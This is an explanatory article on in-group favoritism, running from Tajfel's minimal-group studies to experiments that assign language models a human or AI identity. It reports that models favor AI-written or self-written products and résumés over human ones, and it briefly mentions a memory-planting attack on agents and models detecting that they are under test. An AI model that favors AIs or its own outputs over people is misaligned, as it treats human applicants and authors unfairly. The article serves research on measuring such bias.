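# Assigned human or AI identity and in-group favoritism in language models

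## Group identity and favoritism, in people and in language models

In-group favoritism is treating members of one's own group better than outsiders who are otherwise the same. Social psychologists have studied it in people for more than half a century, and their best-known experiments produced it with groups that existed only as labels. A similar experiment is easy to run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher tells the model in its instructions that it is a human, an AI, or an AI allied with humans, and then gives it a choice that affects humans and other AIs. The assigned identity is the identity the prompt gives the model, whether true or false. The counterpart is the person or system that the model pays, trusts or judges, and the counterpart label is the wording used to describe the counterpart to the model.

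### How a prompt gives a model an identity

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A base model has had only this training, on an enormous body of writing, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given the first lines of a recipe, for example, it produces the rest. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions with good replies, and usually on ratings of its answers. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products. The two stages may push favoritism in different directions, because the model first picks up the habits of the people who wrote the original text and is then trained to behave as the developers decide an assistant should.

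A language model usually receives an assigned identity through the system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. The system prompt sets the task, tone and rules. It can also contain a persona, a character for the model to play, such as a pirate or a Republican voter. The identity statement is the sentence that assigns the identity, such as "You are an AI assistant." Swapping one identity statement for another changes the model's input but not the model itself, so a researcher can present the same choice hundreds of times and vary only that sentence.

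Many current models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This often improves answers to hard problems, and researchers can search this text for mentions of the group label. But the text is not a reliable record of what produced the answer, because a model can omit a consideration that changed its choice.

### Tajfel's minimal groups

In 1969, Jaap Rabbie and Murray Horwitz made an early attempt to find out how little a group needs before its members favor it. They randomly divided Dutch schoolchildren who did not know one another into a green group and a blue group. Brown (2011), in *Social Categorization and Prejudice*, recounts that children rated their own group more favorably if a coin toss had also decided which group would get transistor radios. Children who shared only a color seemed at first to show no such bias, but a follow-up with more children in that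 condition found a difference there too.

Henri Tajfel and colleagues simplified the situation further in 1971. Their participants, boys aged 14 and 15, guessed the number of dots on a screen or chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each boy which group he belonged to, supposedly based on his answers. The assignment was actually random, as Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect*. Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of payoff matrices, dividing money between two others, never himself, whom he knew only by code number and group. Psychologists use the term "minimal groups" for groups defined only by an arbitrary label.

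Each matrix offered a series of paired amounts, from which the participant had to pick one pair. Brown reproduces this one:

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee member | 25 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Kandinsky member | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

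Suppose the participant is in the Kandinsky group. Option 1 gives the Kandinsky member 19 points, the most he can get, and has the largest total, 44, but it gives the Klee member 25. Option 13 gives the Kandinsky member only 7 points but puts him six ahead of the Klee member. Option 7 splits the points evenly. *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness* lists the standard names for these strategies: maximum in-group profit, maximum joint profit, maximum difference and parity.

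Kandinsky participants chose, on average, a point between options 7 and 8. This gave their own member six or seven points fewer than he could have had and left him level or barely ahead. The average is so close to an even split that a wish for fairness could explain most of it. The experimenters therefore presented each matrix at least twice, the second time with the group labels reversed. When the Kandinsky member is in the upper row, option 1 gives him the most points and the largest lead, and also produces the largest combined total. A participant who cares only about fairness picks option 7 both times, and one who only wants the most for his own side picks option 1 both times. Someone who cares about the lead changes his choice between presentations, and researchers use such shifts to score how strongly each strategy influences choices.

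In another matrix, every pair totaled 23 points. A large majority of participants favored their own group, and the mean choice was between 14 to 9 and 13 to 10. Textbook versions can make the effect sound harsher. Lumen Learning, for example, describes a boy who gives 8 points to his own side and 3 to the other, although he could have given 13 to each. The matrix above includes the 8-to-3 pair as option 12, but the average participant chose a much less extreme option.

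Brown counts more than 20 replications in several countries. Tajfel and Michael Billig showed in 1973 that the effect persists even when participants know they were assigned to their group by chance. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that discrimination grows when experimenters present the groups as chosen or remind participants of loyalty, and shrinks when they stress equality. Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), in *The minimal group paradigm*, found no significant in-group bias when there were three groups instead of two, which suggests that some of the effect comes from the opposition of two sides. A comparison between humans and AIs also involves two groups.

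Most of this evidence comes from white, middle-class students in Western countries, as Pechar and Kranton (2016) note in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination*. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, studied 1,850 people from a much broader population and found favoritism in every country. Participants chose between an option that paid them the most and one that paid them slightly less but gave another player much more. The odds of the generous choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other player belonged to their own group. These groups were not quite minimal, however, because participants had first competed for a bonus against someone from the other group.

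### Why a label might matter

The best-known explanation is social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner (1979) set out in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*. According to the theory, people want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to. A group's standing depends on how it compares with other groups, so people can raise their own standing by putting their group ahead. In Tajfel's experiments, money was the only way to do this, which would explain why participants accepted less money for their own group in order to get more than the other group.

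Tajfel and Turner attach the condition that a person must have taken the group membership into his or her self-concept; being defined as a member by others is not enough. An identity statement given to a language model is purely a definition by others. Whether anything in a model corresponds to taking it in, let alone to self-esteem, is an open question.

Self-categorization theory, which John Turner and colleagues developed in the 1980s, relies less on self-esteem. People can classify themselves as individuals, as members of a group, or as human beings. When a group identity becomes salient, they become more like their idea of a typical member and less like their idea of the other group. They also adopt their own group's opinions, and Dominic Abrams and colleagues found in 1990 that people conform more to the answers of in-group members. In Turner's scheme, "human being" is the widest category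 and includes everyone, but when the counterpart may be an AI, humans become one group among others, with AIs as an out-group.

The theory is easier to apply to a language model, which has been trained on plenty of text about what typical Republicans or typical robots are like. But a model that becomes more like the typical member of its assigned group may only be playing a part, as any competent actor would.

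Psychologists raised a version of this problem in 1974, when Harold Gerard and Michael Hoyt argued that Tajfel's participants discriminated because the setup hinted that they should. Tajfel and Turner replied that no experiment on categorization can avoid mentioning the categories. In interviews after the sessions, they noted, participants had no common idea of the "obvious" way to behave, and only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis. They added that even if a hint is enough, this doesn't explain why people pick up a hint to compete so much more readily than a hint to share. The dispute continues in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critique of social psychology, which points out that the procedure removes merit, need and reciprocity, the usual grounds for dividing things, and leaves participants with matrices built to highlight the contrast between groups.

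The same suspicion about language models is called the instruction-following account, in which a model favors a group only because the wording of the prompt suggests that it should. The suspicion is stronger for models than for schoolboys, because developers train models to act on hints in a prompt. Interviews afterwards are also a weaker defense against it with models than with people.

More recent evidence suggests that favoritism may not require groups. The University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual random differences* (2025) describes experiments led by Eliane Deschrijver in which people who had not been divided into groups still favored individuals who resembled them in something as trivial as the result of a coin flip. If that is right, an AI-labelled model that favors an AI-labelled counterpart might be responding to the matching labels rather than to a sense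 of shared group membership.

### Favoring one side and harming the other

A gap between what two groups receive can arise because one gets more than it otherwise would or because the other gets less. A matrix with a fixed total cannot distinguish these causes, since every point given to one recipient is taken from the other. Tajfel and Turner cite better evidence from choices in which both recipients belonged to the same group. Participants came closer to the largest possible total for two in-group members than for two out-group members, although giving the out-group pair more would have taken nothing from the in-group.

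Withholding a benefit is still milder than imposing a loss. Some studies have found that people discriminate less when they hand out fines than when they hand out money, while others, according to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, found no difference. To separate favor from harm, an experiment needs a neutral baseline, such as a counterpart without a label or a model without an assigned identity.

### Turning two groups into one

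Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common in-group identity model holds that when members of two groups come to see themselves as one larger group, they extend to former outsiders the good treatment they reserve for insiders. In a 1989 experiment, Gaertner, Dovidio and colleagues brought together pairs of three-person groups and encouraged them to think of themselves as one group of six, as two groups, or as six separate individuals. Both the single group and the separate individuals showed less bias than the two groups. In the single group, this was mainly because people came to like the former out-group more, while the separate individuals came to like their former group members less.

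This is the closest human precedent for telling a model that it is an AI allied with humans. The fit is imperfect because the model is still an AI, so it belongs to one group by kind and to another by alliance. Gaertner and Dovidio allow for such a dual identity, in which the old groups persist inside the new one. Research on crossed categories is also relevant. Brown describes a study in which boys and girls played games at a table, and each sex rated its own performance higher. The bias disappeared when the experimenter gave out red and blue pens so that each color group contained both boys and girls.

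Outside the laboratory, one category often overrides the other. Cantonese children in Hong Kong preferred their own sex so strongly that they liked Cantonese children of the opposite sex no better than Indian ones. Widening the in-group also still leaves some people outside it. Brown cites an anthropological study of the Nuer of Sudan, whose marriages between villages restrain feuds among them but do not protect foreigners. By analogy, a model allied with humans might treat humans better but treat AIs outside the alliance no better, or worse.

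### Two early studies of language models

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, used pronouns to look for a distinction between "us" and "them" in language models. They had 56 models (77 in a later version of the study) complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are", two thousand per model, and used a separate program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. They gave base models only the two opening words, but added ordinary web text as context for instruction-tuned models because these tended to repeat themselves.

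Across the base models, sentences beginning "We are" had 93% higher odds of being positive than those beginning "They are", while sentences beginning "They are" had 115% higher odds of being negative. Human sentences from the web collections that developers use for training showed the same pattern, with odds 68% and 69% higher. The pattern was generally weaker in instruction-tuned models. In matched comparisons of models of the same size, instruction tuning was associated with significantly less hostility toward "them" but no significant change in warmth toward "us".

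Hu and colleagues then showed that training text directly affects this bias. They trained several small models further on Twitter posts by American partisans, and the two figures rose from 86% and 82% to 361% and 550%. When they removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the posts before training one of these models, GPT-2, its bias stayed at about its original level or fell below it.

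The results show that models pick up the tone in which people write about "us" and "them", and that later training can change it. The study did not vary an assigned identity or a counterpart label. The "we" in its sentences could be any plausible author, such as a company, a football club or an AI.

Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, did vary the model's own identity. They told GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, that it was a Republican or a Democrat, or told it nothing, and asked how far it agreed with six typically Republican and six typically Democratic statements. Each statement went to the model 100 times, in a fresh session every time. The mean scores, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), were these:

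| Assigned identity | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |

Each partisan identity increased the model's agreement with its own side's statements and reduced its agreement with the other side's. The reduction was larger than the increase in both cases, which Dong and colleagues stress as a sign of out-group bias. The comparison is weaker evidence for the Democratic identity, because agreement with Democratic statements was already 2.43 out of a possible 3 and had little room to rise. A model told that it was "Human" kept the political lean it had without any identity.

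The results for gender were similar but less regular. On statements expressing hostility toward men or toward women, a model told to suppose it was a man rejected hostility toward men more firmly than before (−1.80 against −1.06) and hostility toward women less firmly (−2.08 against −2.58). When told to suppose it was a woman, the model rejected hostility toward men less firmly, as in-group favoritism predicts. But it also rejected hostility toward women slightly less firmly (−2.43 against −2.58), contrary to that prediction.

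So the assigned side mostly set the direction of the bias, but it is harder to say how much of this is favoritism. The political prompts did more than name a party. The Republican one also said that the model believed in fewer government services and a free market, and the test then measured agreement with conservative opinions. A model that merely played this part as written would score in much the same way. The same pattern appeared when the prompt gave only the party label or only the description, but it was much weaker.

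Neither study asked models to distribute anything to recipients. Later experiments have models split points between recipients labelled human or AI, or decide whose answers to follow. Some of the point-splitting tasks use two-row, thirteen-column matrices like Tajfel's, and some experiments require the model to give something up to be generous.

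## How the experiments are built and what each explanation predicts

An experiment on assigned identity needs an identity statement, a counterpart label and a choice to measure. Published studies differ in all three, which affects what their results mean.

Some prompts imply more than the identity they assign. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tests whether models go along with the wrong answers of AI and human peers. Its prompt begins "You are an AI assistant taking part in a group study" and adds that some participants are "AI assistants like you" while others are human. The word "assistant" suggests a job of helping people, and "like you" stresses a resemblance. The paper's prompt for arbitrary groups states only that the model is in Group Blue and that other participants are in Blue or Green. If a model follows AI peers more readily than other members of Group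 Blue, the words "like you" may be part of the reason.

Soffer and colleagues labeled each peer's answer as coming from an "AI assistant" or a "human participant". Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, instead labeled a whole group at once. They ran 64 agents, which are language models that act over many rounds and remember earlier ones. In one condition the agents formed two groups, and in the other they formed a single group and learned that everyone in the opposing group was human. Every agent was a "student" from the same school in both conditions, so the design varies the other group's label, not the agent's own identity.

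The experiments measure allocation, trust or judgment. Wang and colleagues measured allocation with 13-column matrices like Tajfel's. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a trust game, in which the model starts with $10 and decides how many whole dollars to send to a partner described as a person, an AI or a device. In the classic version of this game, the experimenter triples the amount sent and the partner decides how much to return. To measure judgment, Soffer and colleagues showed the model seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer and counted how often it switched from its own answer to theirs.

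Some of these choices measure favoritism better than others. A model may send more money to a human because it expects more back, so *Social Priors* also asks the model, in a separate call, what return it expects. A model may follow AI peers because it treats AIs as better at science questions. Splitting points between two strangers removes most such reasons, but a model might still give more to a human because a human can spend money and an AI presumably can't.

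### The crossed design

A full test would cross three identities with two kinds of counterpart. The identity statement tells the model that it is a human, an AI, or an AI allied with humans, and a fourth condition leaves the statement out. The model then divides ten points between a human and an AI about whom it knows nothing else. Each decision takes place in a fresh session. The human is mentioned first in half of the sessions because a model may prefer whichever recipient it reads about first. In a variant, the model meets one counterpart at a time and decides how much to give, which can distinguish favoring one side from harming the other.

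No known published experiment tests all three identities in this way, but several come close. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, told models, truly or falsely, that they were ChatGPT, Gemini or another chatbot. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, had models share points under arbitrary team names. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses further training, rather than a prompt, to teach a model that "I" refers to one of five things, such as its weights (the numbers set during training), its goals or its family of models.

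| Study | The model's own identity | The counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Soffer and colleagues | Its real kind or model family, an arbitrary group, or none | AI or human, same or other model family, Blue or Green |
| Wang and colleagues | A student in every condition | Agents or humans in the other group |
| *Social Priors* | No identity varied by prompt; training varies | A person, an AI or a device |
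| Lehr and colleagues | A true or false model name | Rival models, their companies and chief executives |
| Chen | An arbitrary group | Members of the same or another arbitrary group |
| *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* | One of five self-conceptions, set by training | Other instances of the model, including successors |

The largest gap is the lack of a test that tells models they are human and measures whether they favor humans or AIs. Soffer and colleagues always told models they were AIs in the AI–human comparison, to avoid role-playing. That is a sensible choice for a study of how AI systems influence one another, but it can't show whether the preference changes with the assigned identity. Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was human, but they asked it for political opinions and gave it no human or AI counterpart to favor.

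### Separating a norm from an identity effect

The crossed design matters because a single condition can mix two tendencies. In an invented example, let H be the points the human receives minus the points the AI receives. Under the human identity, the model gives the human 7 points and the AI 3, so H is +4. Under the AI identity, it gives each 5, so H is 0.

Suppose that the model has a human-favoring norm of size N, which raises H by the same amount under either identity. Suppose also that there is an identity effect of size I, which raises H under the human identity and lowers it equally under the AI identity. Then:

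- Human identity: N + I = +4
- AI identity: N − I = 0

Adding the equations gives 2N = 4, so the norm is +2, the average of the two results. Subtracting the lower equation from the upper gives 2I = 4, so the identity effect is 2, half the difference between the results.

On this analysis, the split is even under the AI identity because a 2-point tendency to favor humans cancels a 2-point tendency to favor fellow AIs. A researcher who ran only the AI condition would report no favoritism and miss both tendencies. An average of 0 can also come from a model that gives all ten points to the human in half the trials and all ten to the AI in the rest, so a study should report the spread of individual choices as well as their mean.

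The calculation assumes that the two tendencies add. The two conditions cannot test this assumption, because two equations like these, with two unknowns, always have a solution. The same +4 and 0 could come from a model that has no human-favoring norm, splits evenly under the AI identity and favors its own side only under the human identity. The assumption could also fail under the norm that Wang and colleagues propose, in which agents restrain their bias against humans only when they believe that a human is really there. If an identity statement changes how far the model believes the counterpart label, N would differ between the two conditions.

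The limits of the scale can also distort the result. If the norm were 8 and the identity effect 4, H under the human identity should be +12, but a ten-point split cannot exceed +10. The AI identity would still give +4, so the researcher would calculate a norm of 7 and an identity effect of 3, both too small.

The condition without an identity offers a partial check. If the tendencies add and the model has no identity to favor, H should be +2, halfway between the other results. But omitting the identity statement does not necessarily leave the model without an identity. Developers train chat models to describe themselves as AIs, so a model given no statement may behave much as it does under the AI identity. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, accessed through their APIs with no system prompt, readily agreed that they were versions of Claude. Four newer models that reason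 before answering named their own family correctly in 314 of 320 trials. Even the models that misidentified themselves did so as another AI, not as a person. Counterparts raise a similar problem. Soffer and colleagues point out that a model may assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human.

Assigning models to arbitrary groups provides another check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model in Group Blue gives a Blue recipient 6 points and a Green one 4. Sharing a label then makes a difference of 2 points, the same as the identity effect calculated above. This match would support the calculation but not prove it, because "human" and "AI" carry associations that colors lack.

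Chen's experiments all measure effects by subtraction. For example, the effect of a label is the favoritism a model shows when the labels are visible minus the favoritism when they are hidden, with everything else held constant. Subtracting cancels out any habit present in both conditions, such as a tendency to favor the recipient named first.

### What four accounts predict

Four explanations of why a model might favor one side predict different values of H. The figures in the table continue the invented example.

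| Account | Human | AI | AI allied with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-driven favoritism | +2 | −2 | About 0 if kind and alliance count equally, positive if the alliance counts for more |
| Fixed human-favoring norm | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Instruction following | Positive if the wording hints at siding with humans, otherwise 0 | Negative if the wording hints at siding with AIs, positive if "assistant" suggests serving people | Strongly positive |
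| Mixture of identity and norm | +4 | 0 | About +2, or more if "allied" also works as a hint |

Comparing the human and AI identities is enough to test the fixed-norm explanation, which predicts no difference between them. The comparison is much worse at separating identity from instruction following, because a model that treats "You are an AI" as a request to side with AIs produces the same results as one with a real bias toward its own group. Role-play counts as instruction following here, since the model is writing what a character of that description would do.

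A flat row of +2 is also inconclusive evidence of a norm. A model that ignores the identity statement, perhaps because it has learned that it is not human, would produce the same H in every condition too. A flat row of zeros could mean that the model is fair or that it has detected a test of fairness.

### How often wording and recognition shape results

Both problems are common in research on societies of language models. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 studies from 350 papers against six criteria of validity and finds that 91.1% fail at least one and only 14 meet all six. Some of the criteria, such as a lasting memory and comparison with real human data, matter for simulating a society but not for an experiment in which a model divides points once. Two apply directly to experiments on identity. "Minimal-Control" requires prompts to give the necessary context without cues about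 how to behave, and "Unawareness" requires that the model can't tell what the experiment is testing.

To check for awareness, the auditors gave six recent models the studies' instructions and asked what each simulation was for. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases in an earlier pilot on 39 papers, so the problem seems to grow as models improve. A study failed the check if at least half of the six models recognized its goal. None of the studies they could score on bargaining and dictator games (in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum) passed, and only 15.6% of those on conformity did. Experiments on human and AI counterparts rely heavily on these two kinds of task. Tajfel's matrices also appear in many psychology textbooks, and a model trained on those textbooks may well have learned the expected answer.

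Recognizing a test does not by itself change behavior, but it apparently did in one case in the audit. In a simulation of friendship and enmity among three agents, models often cited the theory being tested in their reasoning, which holds that the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend. The share of outcomes that fit the theory fell from 60.7% to 34.4% when the agents had to infer who liked whom from conversation instead of reading it in the prompt.

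For Minimal-Control, the same six models judged that 50.6% of prompts contained excessive steering. This figure is rough because the models agreed only moderately with human judgments on a sample of 33 simulations and tended to count ordinary descriptions of personality as steering. The audit's reproductions of earlier experiments are better evidence. One earlier study had reported that agents spread fake news through confirmation bias, the habit of believing what fits one's existing views, but its prompt included an instruction to show that bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the story fell from 56% to 33%. In a simulation of how social networks grow, however, the main pattern remained after a redesign.

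A design like Soffer and colleagues' would also fall short of the audit's criteria because it lacks real interaction. The model only reads answers that the researchers have supplied. This is an advantage for testing a label, because the same wrong answer can appear under "AI assistant" in one trial and "human participant" in another, whereas live peers would also differ in what they said.

Under the audit's standards, a prompt can assign a trait without being flawed. In a study of anchoring, the tendency to drift toward a recently seen number, researchers have to show the model a number, but they should not tell it to pay attention to that number. Similarly, researchers studying identity can tell the model "You are an AI" but should not add "AIs should stick together."

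### Why "allied with humans" is ambiguous

"You are an AI allied with humans" lies somewhere between those two sentences. It states a membership, but it also implies how the model should act, because allies are supposed to help each other. If H rises under this identity, the model may have come to treat humans as part of its own group, or it may have followed the instruction implied by "allied". Gaertner and Dovidio's participants, by comparison, learned that they were one group of six, which is a weaker cue about whose side to take.

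A researcher could separate the two meanings by varying them independently. One prompt would tell the model that it is an AI and that it and the human recipient are in Group Blue, while the AI recipient is in Group Green. It would not mention support. A second prompt would leave out the groups and add that people hope the model will support humans in this task. A third would include both statements, and a fourth would include neither. If sharing a group with the human raises H even without the request, group membership has an effect of its own. If only the request has an effect, compliance is the better explanation.

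Another version could keep the word "allied" but have the model divide points among a human, an AI in the same alliance and an AI outside it. If the alliance sets the boundary of the in-group, the allied AI should get about as many points as the human, and both should get more than the outside AI. If the wording is mainly a hint to favor humans, the human should get more than either AI. This version would also show whether widening the in-group reduces the points given to AIs outside it.

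No wording is entirely free of suggestion, as Tajfel and Turner conceded in their reply to critics. But a researcher can compare wordings with stronger and weaker hints and see whether favoritism increases with the strength of the hint.

### Controls for wording

The word "human" in a prompt might improve how a model treats humans through mere exposure, without any effect of identity. To test for this, Lehr and colleagues used negated prompts such as "You are not ChatGPT or any other model trained by OpenAI", which name the same model but withhold the identity. They report that these did not produce as strong a preference for ChatGPT as the positive statement. A model that is not ChatGPT could be any of several others, but one that is "not a human" is presumably an AI, so negating the human identity assigns another one. Mere exposure to the word "human" would then raise H, while identity-driven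 favoritism would lower it. Negation cannot rule out instruction following, however, because a model that follows hints can also follow a negated one.

Asking the model to be neutral tests compliance more directly. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that a model playing a part to please the user should change its behavior when the user asks for an unbiased part instead. They added such an instruction, and the preferences hardly changed. This counts against the simplest form of the instruction-following account, in which the model shows favoritism to please the user and stops when asked. It is weaker evidence against role-play, since the model might keep playing a partisan who believes he is fair. If the favoritism had disappeared, its cause would still have been unclear, because a model can suppress a real tendency when asked. The audit's reproductions suggest also testing the model with the suspected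 hint deleted and then with it reversed. If those two results are similar, the original hint was producing much of the effect.

Invented groups control for what a model already associates with a name. Lehr and colleagues told models that they were "Kingo", a chatbot that does not exist, so praise in the training text could not explain a preference for it. Soffer and colleagues swapped the colors of their arbitrary groups and got almost the same results, and Chen reshuffled the group names for every new set of agents. In experiments on human and AI identities, comparison with an invented group can show how much favoritism a bare label produces. Any favoritism beyond that must come from something else in the prompts, such as what the model has learned about people and machines. Using an invented group does not remove the hint that the label itself may give.

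Testing several paraphrases of a prompt helps show whether a finding depends on one phrase. Chen tried four versions of the prompt, including one in plain prose and one that replaced "group" with "team", and the effect of a bare label varied by 3 to 5 points out of 10. With that much variation, a single wording gives a poor estimate of the size of an effect. Paraphrasing does not help if every version contains the same suggestion, as all rewordings of "allied with humans" probably would.

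Adding a stake tests whether favoritism persists when the model must give up points to show it. In Chen's task without a stake, the model divides ten points between two others and reads "you receive nothing either way"; in the version with a stake, it may also keep points for itself. If the model shows favoritism only because it gives up nothing, the label effect should shrink when a stake is added, and it did. Comparing the two versions needs care, because a model that keeps 4 points has only 6 left to give, so H cannot exceed 6 however strongly the model favors one side. A study should therefore also report each side's share of the points given away. It is also unclear how much losing points matters to a language model, which cannot spend them.

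These controls are informative only if the model accepted the identity it was assigned. Lehr and colleagues checked this by having models match chatbot names with words such as "me" and "mine" or "they" and "them". When they told Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was ChatGPT, 44% of its pairings still fitted its real identity, so a weak effect on its preferences would not have been surprising. A similar check for the human identity could ask the model whether it is a person, in a separate session with the same prompt. A yes would show that the model had registered the statement, but not that it had accepted it, because a model playing the role well would also say yes.

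The counterpart label also needs checking, because a model may doubt that the "human" in a points game exists. Wang and colleagues measured this kind of belief while developing an attack that plants false beliefs in an agent's memory. After a series of rounds, they asked the agent whether it was currently dealing with a real person and recorded the answer as a score from 0 to 1. In the crossed design, a researcher could compare these scores across the assigned identities. If the scores differed, a change in H might reflect a change in who the model thought was receiving the points.

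## How models treat humans and AIs when no identity is assigned

Testing whether an assigned identity changes how a model treats humans and AIs requires knowing how the model treats them without one. The experiments closest to this baseline vary the counterpart, or the author of a text, and leave the model's own identity alone. Two of them fit this description less well, because one gave the model a human persona in every trial and the other retrained the model, although the training concerned the people who use AI rather than the model's own identity.

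### Choosing between human and AI writing

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is more likely to recommend something if an AI wrote the description. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write competing versions. For each product, the model worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For each paper, it received everything except the abstract and had to match the original abstract's length, because AI abstracts otherwise came out two to three times as long. For each film, it received only the title and year.

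A model then read both versions, without being told who had written either, and recommended one product, paper or film. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5, all now several generations old, did both the writing and the choosing.

Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders, because many models tend to choose whichever item they read first. GPT-4 chose the first film 73% of the time. Reversing the order keeps this bias from favoring either the human or the AI text, but the bias still moves the measured preference toward 50%. If a model picked the first item regardless of content in 80% of trials and chose the AI text in 90% of the rest, its measured preference for AI text would be only 58%.

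Models might also choose AI-written descriptions because those descriptions are better. To check this, 13 human research assistants made the same kinds of choices without knowing who had written each description, with six people judging each kind of item. Laurito and colleagues count as bias only how much more often models chose the AI version than people did.

| Item | AI writer | People choosing the AI version | Models choosing the AI version |
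|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, where people preferred the human listing, and absent for films that GPT-3.5 described. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that thirteen people is a small sample for this comparison. The method also works only if any real advantage in the AI text appeals to people at least as much as to models. That seems reasonable for sales copy but less so for abstracts, where a model may notice details that a hurried reader skips. In the film test, the two summaries could also differ in content, because the model writing the AI version had no plot summary to work from.

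### Style or group membership

Even if models do prefer AI writing, that preference may not be in-group favoritism. Unlike Tajfel's participants, these models saw no group label. To show in-group favoritism, a model would have to detect that an AI wrote the text, treat itself as belonging to the same group, and prefer the text for that reason.

A simpler explanation is that training teaches a model to produce a certain style of prose, and the model may rate that style highly wherever it appears. Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which AI prose leads the model to rate the product it describes more highly. They also consider whether some human texts carry signs of the writer's class, nationality or gender that AI prose lacks, and whether these signs lower the model's rating of the product. The bias would then be against certain groups of people rather than humans in general.

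*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models had some ability to tell their own output from that of humans and other models. As further training improved this ability, the models' preference for their own output rose with it. A preference for a model's own text is narrower than a preference for AIs.

Evidence from hiring also points to the narrower preference. The abstract of Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports that models screening résumés preferred those they had written themselves over those written by humans or other models, even when content quality was controlled. The bias against human résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across models.

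If models favored AIs in general as their in-group, they should treat another model's résumé much like their own. A preference for familiar style fits the results better, because a model's own prose is the most familiar to it. Group membership could still play a part if the in-group is the model's own family. A better test would vary the true author and the stated author separately, for example by telling the model that a human wrote half of the AI texts. If the model's preference changed with the stated author, that would support the group explanation, whereas a preference that depended only on the text would support style.

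### Trusting human experts and algorithms

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) labeled the counterparts as human or algorithmic. They started from research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it outperforms a human. In mid-2024 they tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the GPT, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 families.

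In the first experiment, each model rated from 1 to 100 how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease, driving a truck or recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average. The gap ranged from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B, and five of the eight models rated the human higher on all 27 tasks. People in the survey that supplied most of the tasks had favored the human on 77% of them.

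The wording favored the human because it compared a specialist, such as a cardiologist, with just an "algorithm". The gap in trust shrank but did not disappear when Bo and colleagues described the algorithm as a specialist too, and it grew when they replaced "algorithm" with "LLM agent". This is evidence against in-group favoritism, at least in stated trust, because the models trusted the LLM agent least even though it was the most like them.

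In the second experiment, the models placed bets instead of giving ratings. The model saw ten past predictions by a human expert and by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of them getting the next case right. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the human was the better one in half of the trials, so a model that followed the record would have bet on each about equally often. Instead, the models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would commit another crime. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and made no clear choice in the remaining trials.

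The labels seem to cause the preference. When Bo and colleagues ran two of the tasks with a pair of arbitrarily named algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, except for GPT-3.5 in one task.

In January 2026 they repeated both experiments on six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The regression coefficients they report imply these chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task:

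| Models | Human is better | Algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | Over 99% |

Most of the bias in the bets disappeared as models got better at reading the record, and what remains falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Stated trust favored humans in the 2024 ratings but leaned slightly toward algorithms in the 2026 models. The average ratings of humans and algorithms were nearly equal in 2026, but all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favorable writing about AI in the training text may both have contributed.

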